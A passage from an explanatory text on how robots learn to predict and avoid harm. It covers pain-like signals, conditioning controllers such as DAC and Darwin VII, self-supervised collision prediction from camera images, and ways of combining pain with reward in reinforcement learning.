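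A designer could also make the robot learn more slowly from painless encounters than from painful ones. If H falls at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the robot can escape 20 times before its tag drops below 0.3, but this only postpones the next burn. A more principled approach is to treat the outcome of an escaped encounter as unknown and leave H(glow) unchanged unless the robot finds out whether staying would have burned it. An infrared thermometer, which measures temperature from a distance, could show this without a burn. The robot could then keep its tag while the bars are hot and drop it when the heater is cold.

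### Collisions that train the range sensors

Since 1992, Paul Verschure and colleagues have developed Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC), a series of robot controllers that learn from built-in signals of this kind. *Distributed Adaptive Control* (Verschure, 1998) describes the early versions, in which a simulated robot explored a space with obstacles and a target. Its initial reflexes made it back off and turn after a collision, approach when it received a signal from the target, and otherwise drive forward. Its range finder measured the distance to whatever was ahead, but at first the readings didn't affect its movements.

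*A bottom up approach towards the acquisition and expression of sequential representations* (Verschure and Voegtlin, 1999) describes a later simulated robot with 37 range sensors across the front half of its body and 37 collision sensors covering the same area. A collision activated a group of simulated neurons that represented an aversive internal state, and the pattern of activity in the group encoded where the robot had been hit. Learning strengthened the connections from the range sensors to this group, so the distance readings acquired a meaning from the built-in collision signal. After enough bumps on the left, a short distance reading on that side activated the same neurons as a bump, and the robot turned right before it hit anything.

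The learning rule differs from the temporal-difference rule in a way that bears directly on the avoidance problem. Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas (2003), in *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots*, print it in full. For a single cue, let c be 1 when the robot perceives the cue and 0 otherwise, let u be 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and let w be the strength of the learned connection. The activity of the internal state is

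a = u + w × c

and after each step the connection changes by

change in w = η × a × (c − g × w × a)

where η is the learning rate and g a constant. The term in brackets compares the cue that is actually present with the cue the program would expect from the internal state. The temporal-difference rule predicts harm from the cue. This rule predicts the cue from the alarm.

With g = 1, suppose the robot always sees the cue and then collides. Both c and u are 1, so a = 1 + w, and the connection stops changing when w × (1 + w) = 1, at about 0.618. Now suppose the robot has learned to turn away in time. It still sees the cue, but u is 0, so a = w, and the connection stops changing when w × w = 1, at w = 1. Successful avoidance therefore strengthens the tag under this rule, whereas it would erase the tag under the temporal-difference rule.

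Stewart and Wood found the same two values when they rebuilt DAC2, the second version of the controller, and put it through the standard tests of animal conditioning. Animals show extinction, but DAC2 was "completely unable to lose an association". A heater robot with this rule would not burn itself at every second encounter, but it would keep avoiding the glow long after someone had replaced the heater with a lamp.

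DAC2 did badly on other tests too. After training in corridors of one width, it responded just as strongly to corridors of another width, without the gradual drop that animals show. It also did not learn to tell two widths apart when the signal came in only one of them. Stewart and Wood traced this to the missing extinction, because a robot can narrow a tag only by losing part of it. DAC2 also failed when the cue ended before the signal began, as in the silent gap between hum and glow. Its learning depended on the total time that cue and signal overlapped, so one long pairing taught it as much as many short ones.

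The failure most relevant to safety was that DAC2 couldn't learn to recognise when something was absent. It could learn to recognise when it was near a wall, in a corner or in all but the widest corridors, but not when it was away from a wall, because the rule only connects strong readings with strong signals. A robot at the top of a staircase has to recognise an absence, since a sensor pointed at the floor gets nothing back. When Stewart and Wood inverted the range readings, so that a far wall gave a strong signal, DAC2 detected these absences about 95% of the time. But it also gave false detections at least 70% of the time when nothing was absent, so a robot using this as a danger signal would stop in most safe places.

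Verschure's group knew about some of these problems. In the first version, early associations often dominated later ones, and a robot could end up circling an obstacle because it had overgeneralised wall-following. The group added the comparison between expected and actual cues to correct this. A third version added a memory for sequences of percepts and actions. In a simulation of 10,000 time steps, the robot with the second version found 34 targets and had 106 collisions, while the robot with the third version found 53 targets and had 73 collisions. The better robot had learned to avoid many collisions but was still far from safe.

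Verschure and colleagues then tested the controller on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, with a colour camera. A yellow wall enclosed the arena, coloured patches marked the floor, and lamps lit the target areas. With the sequence memory switched off, the robot linked yellow with collisions and learned to turn away from the wall, but it found the targets only by chance. With the memory on, it used the coloured patches to find its way back to the lights. The "collisions" were readings from infrared sensors at the front, which also detect an object just before contact, so the robot could learn without being damaged.

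The same paper shows how much a robot's behaviour affects what it can learn from. In simulation, robots with the sequence memory kept to established routes and saw less varied stimuli. This change in input made the part of the controller that learned about cues more stable, even though the memory had no direct connection to it. When the team froze cue learning early, performance dropped sharply. Changing their own input helped the DAC robots, and a robot that avoids the heater also changes its input, because it no longer sees what the bars do.

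### Innate and acquired value

In his 1992 book *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*, Gerald Edelman argued that to learn, an animal needs a connection to value systems as well as the ability to sort and remember what it perceives. Value systems are separate parts of the brain whose preferences evolution has set. Edelman's group built its robots around this idea, with the designer setting the preferences instead of evolution.

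*Value-dependent selection in the brain* (Friston and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes events with innate value, which activate the value system from the start, as a burn does in the heater robot, from events with acquired value, which come to activate it through learning. In the paper's simulation, the connections leading into the value system could change, so a neutral cue that regularly came before an innately valued event could come to activate the system on its own. That cue could then give value to further cues. The term γ × H(next percept) has the same role in the temporal-difference rule.

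Acquired value might also help with the avoidance problem. Suppose the heater robot had a value system of this kind, and the sight of the glow had come to trigger it. When the robot turned away, it would not get burned, but the glow would still trigger the value signal, which could renew the link between seeing the glow and turning. If the designer cut the learned route from the camera to the value system, the avoidance would probably fade, because nothing would renew that link. The remedy would last only as long as the learned route did not also weaken for lack of burns.

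Krichmar and Edelman (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, describe Darwin VII, the robot that gripped and "tasted" steel blocks. The blocks were six-centimetre cubes with stripes or blobs on top. When the robot came near, the striped blocks gave off a 3.9-kilohertz tone and the blocks with blobs a 3.3-kilohertz tone. The robot had only a few built-in behaviours. It drove forward, backed away from the edges of its arena, and closed its gripper on any block that entered it.

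The supplement to *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, by Edelman, describes the wiring of Darwin VII. One set of simulated taste neurons responded to high conductance and had fixed connections to the neurons for approach. Another set responded to low conductance and had fixed connections to the neurons for retreat. The areas for vision and hearing also had connections to the approach and retreat neurons, but these were too weak at first to make the robot move. Both tastes activated the value system, whose neurons all responded briefly and uniformly. Its signal built up to a peak about a second after the taste and increased the rate at which connections changed throughout the network. The value signal thus determined when the robot learned, while the fixed wiring from taste to approach or retreat determined whether a percept was tagged as good or bad. A striped pattern got a good tag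 because the neurons for approach were active when the value signal arrived.

Edelman's group trained seven "subjects" using the same physical robot, but each began with different random connections and had its own history in the arena. At first, they picked up good and bad blocks equally often. The success rate of more than 90% was for the seven as a group, after ten good blocks and ten bad ones. Krichmar (2002), in the abstract of a talk also called *Machine Psychology*, adds that each subject's connections had changed in a very different pattern, even though the subjects sorted the blocks in similar ways. He also reports second-order conditioning and effects of giving good and bad events different learning rates.

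Learning in twenty blocks is fast, but the task was easy. The floor and walls were black, the blocks came in two designs, and the robot's simulated visual system had neurons built to respond to blobs and to short horizontal and vertical lines, so the designers had supplied nearly the right features in advance. They also used taste only as a stand-in for harm, so the experiment shows that a built-in signal can give value to sights and sounds, but not that the resulting tags protect a body.

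Edelman describes a robot relearning after his team swapped the good and bad tastes. The avoidance problem makes this harder than it looks. A trained robot soon learns that striped blocks now taste bad, because it keeps gripping them. Because it avoids blobs, it can learn that they now taste good only if it grips one by mistake. The few errors that remained after training may have helped it relearn.

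The two schools disagreed about which learning rule was better. Verschure reported that "value based" rules did rather poorly compared with his own in a task where a larger robot sorted blocks by sight. The comparison can't settle the matter, because he designed one of the competing rules and his 1998 summary gives no figures. His more basic objection was that relying on a single signal broadcast to the whole network means assuming too much about how brains learn. That objection matters less to an engineer, who can broadcast whatever signal is useful.

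### A robot that learns from a staged injury

Feng and Zeng (2022), in *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network*, built a model whose first step is to detect damage itself, which neither DAC nor Darwin VII tried to do. They used a spiking network to control a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In a spiking network, simulated neurons communicate by brief pulses, as biological neurons do, and the timing of the pulses matters.

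The robot's pain signal comes from a failed prediction. The robot first moved its left arm at random while its program recorded the joint angles and the hand's position in the camera image. From this, the network learned where the hand should appear for any combination of angles. During the task, the network predicts the hand's position from the arm's last state and the latest command. The prediction inhibits a group of error neurons, and the actual sensor data excites them. These effects cancel out if the prediction matches the data; otherwise, the error neurons fire and activate the pain neurons.

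Feng and Zeng could not break the robot's arm, so they simulated two injuries. In the first, they treated a straight arm as healthy and a bent one as broken. The program did not use the elbow's sensor, and when someone bent the elbow with a black object, the hand was not where the network predicted. In the second, the black object struck a touch sensor on the arm and the program stopped carrying out movement commands, as if the motors had failed. Both times, the pain neurons fired and the robot said "OUCH!"

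This way of detecting injury needs no threshold borrowed from human skin. It can also catch faults that no dedicated sensor covers, as long as they affect how the arm moves. But it detects unexpected movement rather than damage itself, so a child who gently lifts the robot's arm produces the same mismatch as a broken elbow. A motor that slowly overheats produces no mismatch until the arm stops moving properly.

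In the second task, the pain signal gave a tag to the sight of the black object. A group of cue neurons represented the object, and their connections to the pain neurons changed according to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that depends on which neuron fires first. If a cue neuron fires t milliseconds before a pain neuron, the connection grows by

0.5 × e^(−t/10)

If the visual neuron fires t milliseconds after the pain neuron, the connection between them shrinks by 0.1 × e^(−t/10). If the visual neuron fires first, the connection grows by about 0.3 for a lead of 5 milliseconds, about 0.07 for 20 milliseconds, and almost nothing for 100 milliseconds. After the staged injuries, the sight of the black object alone made the pain neurons fire, and the robot moved to avoid it.

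The short time window limits what the robot can learn. The black object was in view at the moment of the injury, so cue and pain neurons could fire almost together. The heater's hum comes seconds before the burn, so this rule would not connect the two unless the hum continued until the burn or other neurons kept a memory of it. The rule also makes extinction difficult. When the robot sees the object again, the cue neurons fire and the pain neurons follow, which is the order that strengthens a connection. If learning stays switched on, every harmless encounter should strengthen the tag, much as in DAC.

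Feng and Zeng compared their network with an earlier model of the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in pain. Over 20 simulated trials, activity in both models rose when a prediction began, rose again when the feedback contradicted it, and fell to zero at the end. They compared only the shapes of the curves because the two models use different units for activity. The similarity is weak evidence that the network works the way the brain region does, and it doesn't show that the network protects a robot.

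On that point, the paper reports demonstrations but no success rate. Feng and Zeng acknowledge that they tested the model only in conditions they had designed for it. The robot learned what to avoid, but they programmed the avoidance movement by hand. An electronic skin like the one from Hong Kong, which signals a real cut by a missing pulse, could replace the staged injury with an actual one. The cue would still be a single black object chosen by the experimenters, which is far simpler to tag than the raw images later researchers used to train deep networks to predict crashes.

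## Predicting harm from camera images

Feng and Zeng's robot had to recognise only one black object, and Edelman's team built neurons that detect stripes and blobs into their robot. But in an ordinary room, a camera delivers many thousands of pixels per image, and nobody knows in advance which of them help predict a bump or a burn. An engineer can leave this problem to a deep network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections that learns from examples which patterns matter. The network computes a number for each new image, so the robot no longer needs to store one for each percept.

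The robot first drives around, recording camera images together with signals from its body, such as jolts, motor currents or a pain signal. A program then labels each image by whether harm followed within a set time. Next, a neural network learns to predict the labels from the images. Finally, the robot runs the network on live images and steers away from anything with a high predicted risk of harm. Engineers call this self-supervised learning because the labels come from the robot's own body rather than from a person.

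### Labelling a ten-frame recording

Suppose the heater robot takes two pictures a second while it rolls toward a chair, and its bumper hits the chair at frame 10. The program labels a frame 1 if a collision followed within the window and 0 if not. It leaves out frame 10 because a warning then would come too late.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
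| Window of three frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Window of six frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the three-frame window, the network learns to warn at most 1.5 seconds before a bump. If the robot needs a second to brake, that leaves half a second. The six-frame window allows three seconds' warning and provides twice as many examples of danger per bump, but its labels are less reliable. At frame 4 the chair is still a small shape across the room, and on other drives the robot may have turned aside after the same view. Similar images are then labeled 1 in one recording and 0 in another, so the network can at best predict how often such a view led to a bump.

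In *Collision Replay*, Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey (2021) labelled each frame with the number of steps until the bump, instead of using a single yes-or-no window. If the bump came at frame 10, frame 9 would get a 1 and frame 1 a 9. Their simulated robot moved at random through photorealistic buildings, so most of these counts overstated the distance to the obstacle. A robot that starts 20 steps from a wall and moves toward it 80% of the time needs 33 steps on average to reach it, so a network that learned the average would put the wall too far away. They therefore trained their network to give a probability for each count, from 0 up to "10 or more", and took the shortest reasonably likely count as the distance.

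These labels all do in one pass what the temporal-difference rule does one step at a time, but the program needs a recording that contains the harm.

### An arm that anticipates touch

Sur and Ben Amor (2017) used the method in *Robots that anticipate pain* to predict when something would push a robot. Sur's master's thesis, *Robots that Anticipate Pain* (2017), gives the fullest account and describes two networks.

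The first network supplies the labels. It predicts the joint angles, speeds, accelerations and hand position that should follow from the arm's current state and next command. It learned this from small random movements of the arm. When the measured state differs from the prediction by much more than the network's uncertainty, the program counts the difference as a push from outside. Feng and Zeng's robot later also got its pain signal from a failed prediction.

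The second network receives the last ten camera images, each 64 by 64 pixels, along with the arm's states and commands. It predicts the probability of a push at each of the next ten steps, which cover two seconds at five steps per second.

The network was trained and tuned on data from ten people and tested on data from three others. They walked up to a moving arm and touched it wherever they liked. In 40 to 50% of the approaches they only pretended and turned back, so the network could not simply predict a touch whenever someone approached. Using a depth camera, which measures distance at each pixel, the network predicted 80% of the moments of contact one step ahead, but only 45% of its alarms were correct. Ten steps ahead, it predicted 65%, and 25% of its alarms were correct. Sur attributes most of the false alarms to predictions that came slightly too early. By a looser measure, which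 counted a success if all ten predictions responded before a touch, the network succeeded about 90% of the time for two of the test subjects and 75% for the third.

In a simulated test, the network trained on a bar that rotated clockwise and hit the arm. When the bar rotated the other way, one version still predicted 86% of the collisions, but it did so by raising the alarm most of the time, and only 7% of its alarms were correct. It had learned how a clockwise bar looks before it hits, but not how objects approach in general.

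Sur tested only prediction, and the arm took no evasive action. In a later position paper, *Should Robots Feel Pain?*, Richardson, Sur and Ben Amor proposed two tests that would require evasion: completing a task with an arm next to a rotating bar, and dodging thrown balls. They ruled out fixed rules such as "pain is torque above a limit" because they thought it infeasible to program every harmful state in advance. The two-network design has no torque limit, but its designers still decided that an unexpected push counts as pain.

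### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

For *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta set out to record as many crashes as possible. They put a cheap hobby drone in a protective hull and had it fly in a random straight line until it hit something, then return and pick a new direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor places over 40 hours of flight, or about once every 12.5 seconds. The accelerometer recorded the moment of each crash. The program labelled images from the first part of each flight safe and those from the last part dangerous, and discarded the middle ones because their correct label was unclear. In the ten-frame example, it might label frames 1 to 3 safe and frames 7 to 9 dangerous.

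The network predicted only whether flying straight ahead was safe. To steer the drone, Gandhi and colleagues ran the network on the whole image and on crops of its left and right sides. If straight ahead looked safe enough, the drone flew on and veered toward the safer side. Otherwise, it stopped and turned until the way ahead was clear.

The crash-trained drone flew five times in each of six indoor settings, two of which it knew from training. In a bare hallway it covered 115 metres on average before a collision, compared with 25 for a drone that steered by a network's depth estimates and 96 for human pilots who saw only the camera image. Near a glass door the figures were 28, 3 and 84 metres. The crash-trained drone beat the depth-based one in all six settings and the human pilots in two. Glass makes a depth estimator overestimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, but the crash-trained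 drone had learned from labelled images of its own collisions with glass.

### Ground that shakes and blocks that burn

A robot's body can measure other kinds of harm besides collisions. In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) also labelled rough ground. Their 17-kilogram wheeled robot drove at random for 42 hours, 34 in urban terrain and 8 off-road. A motion sensor recorded how much the robot shook, and shaking above a threshold was labelled "bumpy". Off-road, a sudden loss of motion counted as a collision. In the urban area, the team instead counted near misses detected by a laser range finder, to avoid damaging property. A person wrote each of the short programs that turned sensor readings into labels (AIhub, *BADGR*, 2020).

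This network takes an image and a planned series of movements, and predicts where the robot would be at each step and whether it would collide or be on bumpy ground. The robot compares many plans several times a second. Because each prediction belongs to a planned movement, successful escapes don't erase the warning the way they did with the heater's glow.

In 25 urban runs, the camera-based robot reached its goal every time, with an average bumpiness of 8.7. A robot that steered by the laser range finder also always reached its goal, but with a bumpiness of 13.3, because it drove across the grass. The camera-based robot had learned to use the paved paths without being told to. Off-road, the laser-guided robot sometimes gave up when surrounded by tall grass, which it treated as a solid obstacle. The camera-based robot drove through because it had learned that some tall grass gives way.

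Both robots in these driving and flying experiments learned first and avoided harm afterwards. In *Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation*, Junge, Qiu and Hughes combined the learning with a reflex that protects the robot while it learns. Their gripper, built at the Swiss university EPFL, cleared blocks from a mock stove with round hotplates and red indicator lights. When a temperature sensor in the gripper's finger passed a limit, an analog circuit overrode the controller and briefly applied 30 volts to a 12-volt motor. This made the gripper let go about twice as fast as when the controller operated it.

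The same signal labelled the block as hot in a picture taken from above. After each set-up with at least one burn, an object-detection network was retrained on all the pictures so far. At first the robot chose blocks at random, but it did so less often after each round of training. Its predictions improved over 30 set-ups, and it judged 14 of the last 15 correctly. Junge and colleagues then pasted a picture of a block into 225 positions on an image of the stove and ran the network on each, which produced a map of where a block would be hot, including places the gripper had never touched. The blocks counted as hot from just over 30 °C, so the experiment tested the learning without real danger to the gripper.

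### Starting from pretrained networks

The drone's network had already learned to classify everyday photographs before its first crash, and recent systems rely much more on such pretraining. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models* (2026) cites the scarcity of robot data as its reason for using UniDepth, a ready-made network that estimates depth from images, to avoid moving obstacles. With this approach, the robot doesn't have to learn from collisions. But distances alone don't reveal whether tall grass will give way, so a robot still needs signals from its body to find that out.

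*Learning to Predict Mobile Robot Stability in Off-Road Environments* (2025) describes near-to-far learning, in which the vibration under a robot on rough ground supplies labels for training a model to judge the ground ahead from camera images. Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* with Spot, a four-legged robot, and Husky, a wheeled one, using about 50,000 images of 11 kinds of terrain. A small network compresses readings from the motors, joints and motion sensor into a short list of numbers. The closer this list is to the average list from five minutes on smooth asphalt, the higher the terrain scores. These scores then train a visual network built on DINOv3, a large pretrained image network that is not trained further.

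The robot can keep learning as it walks, which the 2020 system could not do without retraining from scratch. The program stores 200 varied examples and retrains on them so that new terrain does not overwrite what the network learned about old terrain. The method needs no hand-written formula for bumpiness, but a person still has to choose asphalt as the standard, and a surface that produces different readings from asphalt scores lower even if it is just as good. Hindel and colleagues answer that their scores correlate with the energy the robot uses on each terrain.

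The cost of terrain also depends on the vehicle and its direction of travel. A rut may be easy to drive along but hard to cross, and a large wheel may roll over a stone that stops a small one. *DGT-Map* (2026) therefore uses cameras and motion sensors to learn a cost between 0 and 1 for each combination of place, direction and vehicle. *TravSUITE* (Triest and Shaban, 2026) also starts from pretrained vision networks but learns costs by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for costs that would make recorded drives the best choice. A robot trained this way can learn a driver's preferences without measuring the jolts that shaped them.

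*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts, before a robot arm's gripper closes, whether the grasp will fail. A pretrained image network, DINOv2, condenses the views from three cameras into a list of numbers. A world model, a network trained on unlabelled recordings, predicts how the robot's actions will change those numbers. A small classifier then estimates the probability of failure from the numbers predicted for after the grasp. Training the classifier takes only about 250 labelled attempts per task. The robot stops if the probability exceeds a threshold.

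In 50 monitored attempts with a cup, the system flagged 88% of the failures and 8% of the good grasps. With a box, it flagged every failure but also a quarter of the good grasps. Zheng and colleagues also measured how often a failed grasp got a higher risk score than a successful one. For the cup, this happened 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a simpler method without the world model. The difference was much smaller for the box, at 96.6% compared with 96.3%. Dropping a cup fails the task but doesn't damage the gripper, so the labels represent what the user wants. *Move, don't think* (October 2026) comes closer to predicting harm to the robot's body. It uses a world model of short-range proximity sensors instead of cameras to predict which movements would lead to contact.

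General-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images, don't make these methods unnecessary. In May 2026, *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* tested several of them. They recognised collisions between the robot and its surroundings with an average accuracy of 21.5%, and impending ones with 34.1%. They were far better at recognising when the robot touched a person, but with a person in view, they often missed that the robot was heading for a wall or a piece of furniture. Newer models may well score higher, but predicting collisions also requires information about how far the particular robot's body extends, which pictures from the internet can't provide.

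### Rare harm and missing labels

Harm is rare in most recordings. In Sur's test data, contact occurred at 297 of 9,000 moments, so a network that never predicted contact would have been right 96.7% of the time while missing every contact. The usual remedy is to give errors on the rare cases more weight in training. Sur multiplied them by three. Zheng and colleagues set the weights so that failures and successes count equally overall. If 50 of 250 grasps had failed, each failure would get a weight of 2.5 and each success 0.625. But weighting adds no new kinds of failure to the data, and it distorts the predicted probabilities, because the network learns as if half of all grasps failed. An output of 0.5 no longer means an even chance of failure, and the threshold for stopping has to allow for that.

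Crashing on purpose produces many more examples of harm, but it can't supply labels for places the robot avoids. Kahn and colleagues explicitly assume that their robot can learn only about events it has experienced and measured. Gandhi and colleagues point out that recordings of careful human pilots have the same gap, since people don't fly drones into avoidable obstacles. The mock stove has a less obvious version of the problem, because the gripper measured the temperature only of blocks it picked up. An object detector normally treats anything unmarked in a training picture as background, so a hot block that the gripper had left alone could count as safe. Pasting virtual blocks into the picture extends what the network has learned to new places, but can't show whether it holds there.

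### Confident predictions in unfamiliar places

A network trained to output a probability does so for every image, including images unlike anything in its training data. When Kahn and colleagues moved their robot to an area it had not trained in, it crashed on every trial. After three more hours of data from the new area, it succeeded on every trial, but collecting that data involved collisions that the predictions were meant to prevent.

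A common reply is to estimate uncertainty, for example by training several networks on the same data and treating disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar ground. The robot can then slow down or keep away. Triest and Shaban build uncertainty into their off-road system. But uncertainty doesn't measure harm, since many unfamiliar things are harmless and some familiar ones are harmful. Zheng and colleagues compared their system with two detectors that look for departures from successful grasps. With the box, these detectors gave a failed grasp a higher score than a successful one only 28% and 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. A robot that keeps away from every unfamiliar place also never gets the labels that would make those places familiar.

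### What the labels cost

Collecting labels wears out hardware. Gandhi and colleagues could crash their drone 11,500 times because its hull was cheap and easy to replace. The 17-kilogram robot sometimes flipped over, and someone had to set it upright. Collecting data about staircases this way would be impractical with an expensive humanoid.

Simulated collisions do no damage. Raistrick and colleagues trained on them, and suggested that where real collisions are unsafe, a proximity sensor could count any approach within about 10 centimetres as a bump. This protects the robot, but the network then learns to predict closeness rather than collision, so it again treats tall grass as an obstacle. Gandhi and colleagues doubted that simulated training would carry over to cluttered rooms, since the drones trained that way had mostly flown in empty corridors. A simulator also contains only the harms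 that its programmers put in, so a robot trained in one without heat can't learn there that a heater burns.

A soft body lets a robot survive the collisions it learns from, as the hull did for the drone. It doesn't protect against heat or a fall down the stairs, and it changes what the robot learns. A padded robot that labels harm by how hard it is jolted may label a table edge harmless, and that label becomes wrong if someone removes the padding.

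Driving slowly also reduces the damage from each bump, but jolts at low speed are poor predictors of jolts at high speed. According to *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), many systems learn a single penalty for crossing each place, whatever the speed. They can't recommend slowing down for a mildly bumpy road, and they mark a ditch as impassable even if a fast vehicle could jump it. A network that takes the planned speed as an input could in principle make these distinctions. But if it was trained only at walking pace, its predictions are least reliable for fast plans, because its training data included none.

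### When a prediction becomes an evaluation

A robot that can predict a collision still needs a rule for judging whether the collision is good or bad. Kahn and colleagues ran their robot with and without a penalty for rough ground. The network predicted bumps in both cases, but the average bumpiness was 8.7 with the penalty and 15.0 without it. The only change was in the formula for choosing between plans, which a person had written. An engineer who wanted to test the suspension could reverse the sign of the penalty, and the robot would use the same predictions to seek out the roughest ground.

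Sur's robot arm could predict a push two seconds ahead and carry on exactly as before, so the prediction had no more effect on its behavior than a rating in a log file. A collision may be bad for the robot whether or not anything acts on the forecast, but the forecast only describes the collision.

The objection is stronger when the label comes from a pain signal, because the designer has already marked that signal as bad. Even then, the network is trained the same way whether the label means "pain" or "orange". The prediction becomes an evaluation when another part of the controller uses it to change what the robot does, attends to or learns. On the mock stove, the gripper lost 2 points for picking up a hot block and earned 1 for a cold one, so apart from its random trials it picked up a block only if the predicted chance of heat was below one third. If the penalty were 1 point, the limit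 would rise to one half. The gripper would then pick up a block with a predicted 40% chance of being hot, which it would have left alone under the 2-point penalty, even though the network's prediction was the same.

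## How pain enters the choice of action

On the mock stove, the size of the penalty for a burn determined which blocks the gripper picked up. A penalty is one of four ways to let pain affect what a robot does. Suppose the robot earns a reward r at each step of its task and its damage sensors produce a pain signal h.

- As a penalty, pain reduces the reward before the robot learns from it: learning signal = r − w × h. The weight w sets how much reward one unit of pain cancels.
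- As an extra input, pain becomes part of what the robot perceives: action = policy(percept, h), where the policy is the robot's learned rule for choosing. The learning signal is still r.
- As a separate value, pain gets its own prediction. The robot learns expected reward Q and expected harm H, and combines them only when it chooses: score(action) = Q(action) − w × H(action).
- As a constraint, pain rules actions out. The robot takes the action with the highest Q among those with H ≤ cap.

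Suppose the heater robot can reach its charging station by two routes. Route A is short but brushes the hot bars, so it gives a reward of 10 and causes 9 units of pain. Route B is long and safe, and gives a reward of 1 with no pain. If pain is a penalty with weight 1, both routes score 1, and the robot is as likely to burn itself as not. A cap of 2 on harm leaves only route B. If pain is only an input, the robot takes route A, because pain doesn't lower the route's score. If the robot stores separate values for reward and pain, the routes still tie at weight 1, but the designer can later raise the weight or add a cap, and the robot doesn't have to burn itself again to learn which route is better.

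### Punishment against input in a reaching task

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues compared penalties with inputs on a simplified computer model of a Nao robot's arm, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint. The hand had to come within 10 millimetres of a target. The pain signal was zero except in the outer 10% at either end of a joint's range, where it was

n = e^(−0.5 × (d/m)²)

Here d is the distance from the joint's mechanical stop and m is the width of the outer zone. The shoulder turns through 94 degrees, so its zone is 9.4 degrees wide. The signal jumps from 0 to 0.61 when the joint enters the zone, then rises to 1 at the stop.

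One neural network, the actor, chose the joint movements. Another, the critic, predicted future reward by temporal-difference learning. The actor shifted toward an action only when the result was better than the critic had predicted. The team trained four versions: one with reward only, one that added punishment, one that added pain as an input, and one that added both. An automatic search tuned the settings of each version separately. It set the reward for reaching the target at 10 points in every version. In the two versions with punishment, it set the maximum punishment at 0.1 points per step, the smallest value available.

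Each version practised 1,000 movements in each of 20 rounds, and the team then tested it on 1,000 others. The results average over the four best settings for each version, with ten random starts each:

| Version | Final error | Pain per movement after training | Steps per movement | Error summed over rounds | Pain summed over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 39 mm | 3.9 | 8.4 | 1.17 m | 95 |
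| Punishment | 36 mm | 4.9 | 8.6 | 1.69 m | 143 |
| Pain as input | 27 mm | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.15 m | 92 |
| Both | 35 mm | 4.7 | 8.4 | 1.39 m | 121 |

Pain as an input did best in every column, but its lead over reward alone after training could be due to chance. Even the 31% drop in final error has a p-value of 0.15, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up in about 15% of such comparisons if the input had no effect. Its lead over punishment, with 36% less pain and 6% fewer steps, is more reliable. The most reliable result is that punishment raised the error by 44% and the pain by 50% during training, compared with reward alone, though it did not make the final error worse.

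Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that adding reward and punishment together makes the learning signal ambiguous. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives 10, the same as a reward of 10 with no punishment. This ambiguity can't have arisen at any single step of their own experiment, where the reward was 10 or 0 and the punishment at most 0.1. A total of 9.9, for example, could only mean that the hand had reached the target with both joints at their stops. Another possible cause of the slow learning is the actor's learning rule. It made no update when a result was worse than predicted, so a punishment could never push the actor directly away from an action. The slow learning may therefore be partly specific to this algorithm.

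The pain signal probably helped the networks by making positions near the stops easier to tell apart from others. It gave them no new information, because the program calculated it from joint angles they already received. The reward did not penalize pain, so pain probably fell only because the movements became more direct. An arm pressed against its stop wastes steps. If a painful movement had been quicker, the reward would have favored it.

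*The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, a follow-up by Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, tested four shapes of signal. All-or-nothing punishment, the most common kind, did worst on almost every measure. With a curve the paper calls smooth, punishment reached a final error of 24 mm, the lowest of any version in either study. Pain per movement was 1.7, compared with 3.6 when the same curve served as an input. But learning was slower than with any other shape, with a summed error of 1.99 m. The paper describes the smooth curve as having no jump at the edge of the zone, yet the printed formula would jump to 0.95 there, so it is unclear which shape produced these results.

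An earlier reaching study by Tamosiunaite and colleagues found that punishing joint limits speeds up learning. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues call that a "lucky" case because the earlier team used one pair of start and target positions at a time and did not tune its settings systematically. For a real arm, the slow learning matters more than the final result suggests, because the arm has to get through training without breaking.

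### Learning harm separately

In 2008, Balkenius and Winberg gave a maze-learning program a module that learned only about punishment. As Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe it, the module stored exact arrangements of nearby obstacles together with the actions that had led to punishment there, and suppressed those actions when the same arrangement came up again. The rest of the program used broader descriptions, so it could apply what it learned about useful moves in one place to other places, while the warnings applied only to the arrangements where punishment had occurred. With the module, the program needed fewer steps in total to solve a maze, but it had to be punished in each new arrangement before it could learn which actions to avoid there.

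*Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013) proposes two complete models, one for future reward and one for future punishment. Neither gives a negative number, so a prediction of zero always means nothing is coming. In a single signed prediction, zero can also mean that a large reward and an equally large punishment are both coming.

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, gave a further reason for separate learning. They argue that best-case predictions such as those of Q-learning do not always lead to the safest behaviour. Their algorithm, MaxPain, keeps the best case for reward and learns the worst case for harm:

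Q(percept, action) moves toward r + γ × (highest Q at the next percept)

H(percept, action) moves toward h + γ × (highest H at the next percept)

Under Q-learning, the heater's hum lost its tag because the robot could still turn at the glow. MaxPain calculates harm as if the robot will drive on, so with the same discount of 0.9, driving on at the hum has an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A program that learns only one combined value can't pair this worst case for harm with the best case for reward, because the two cases can require different next actions. The worst-case assumption suits a robot that can't yet rely on turning in time, but it is too cautious for one that always turns at the glow, which may then avoid half the room because it can hear the hum.

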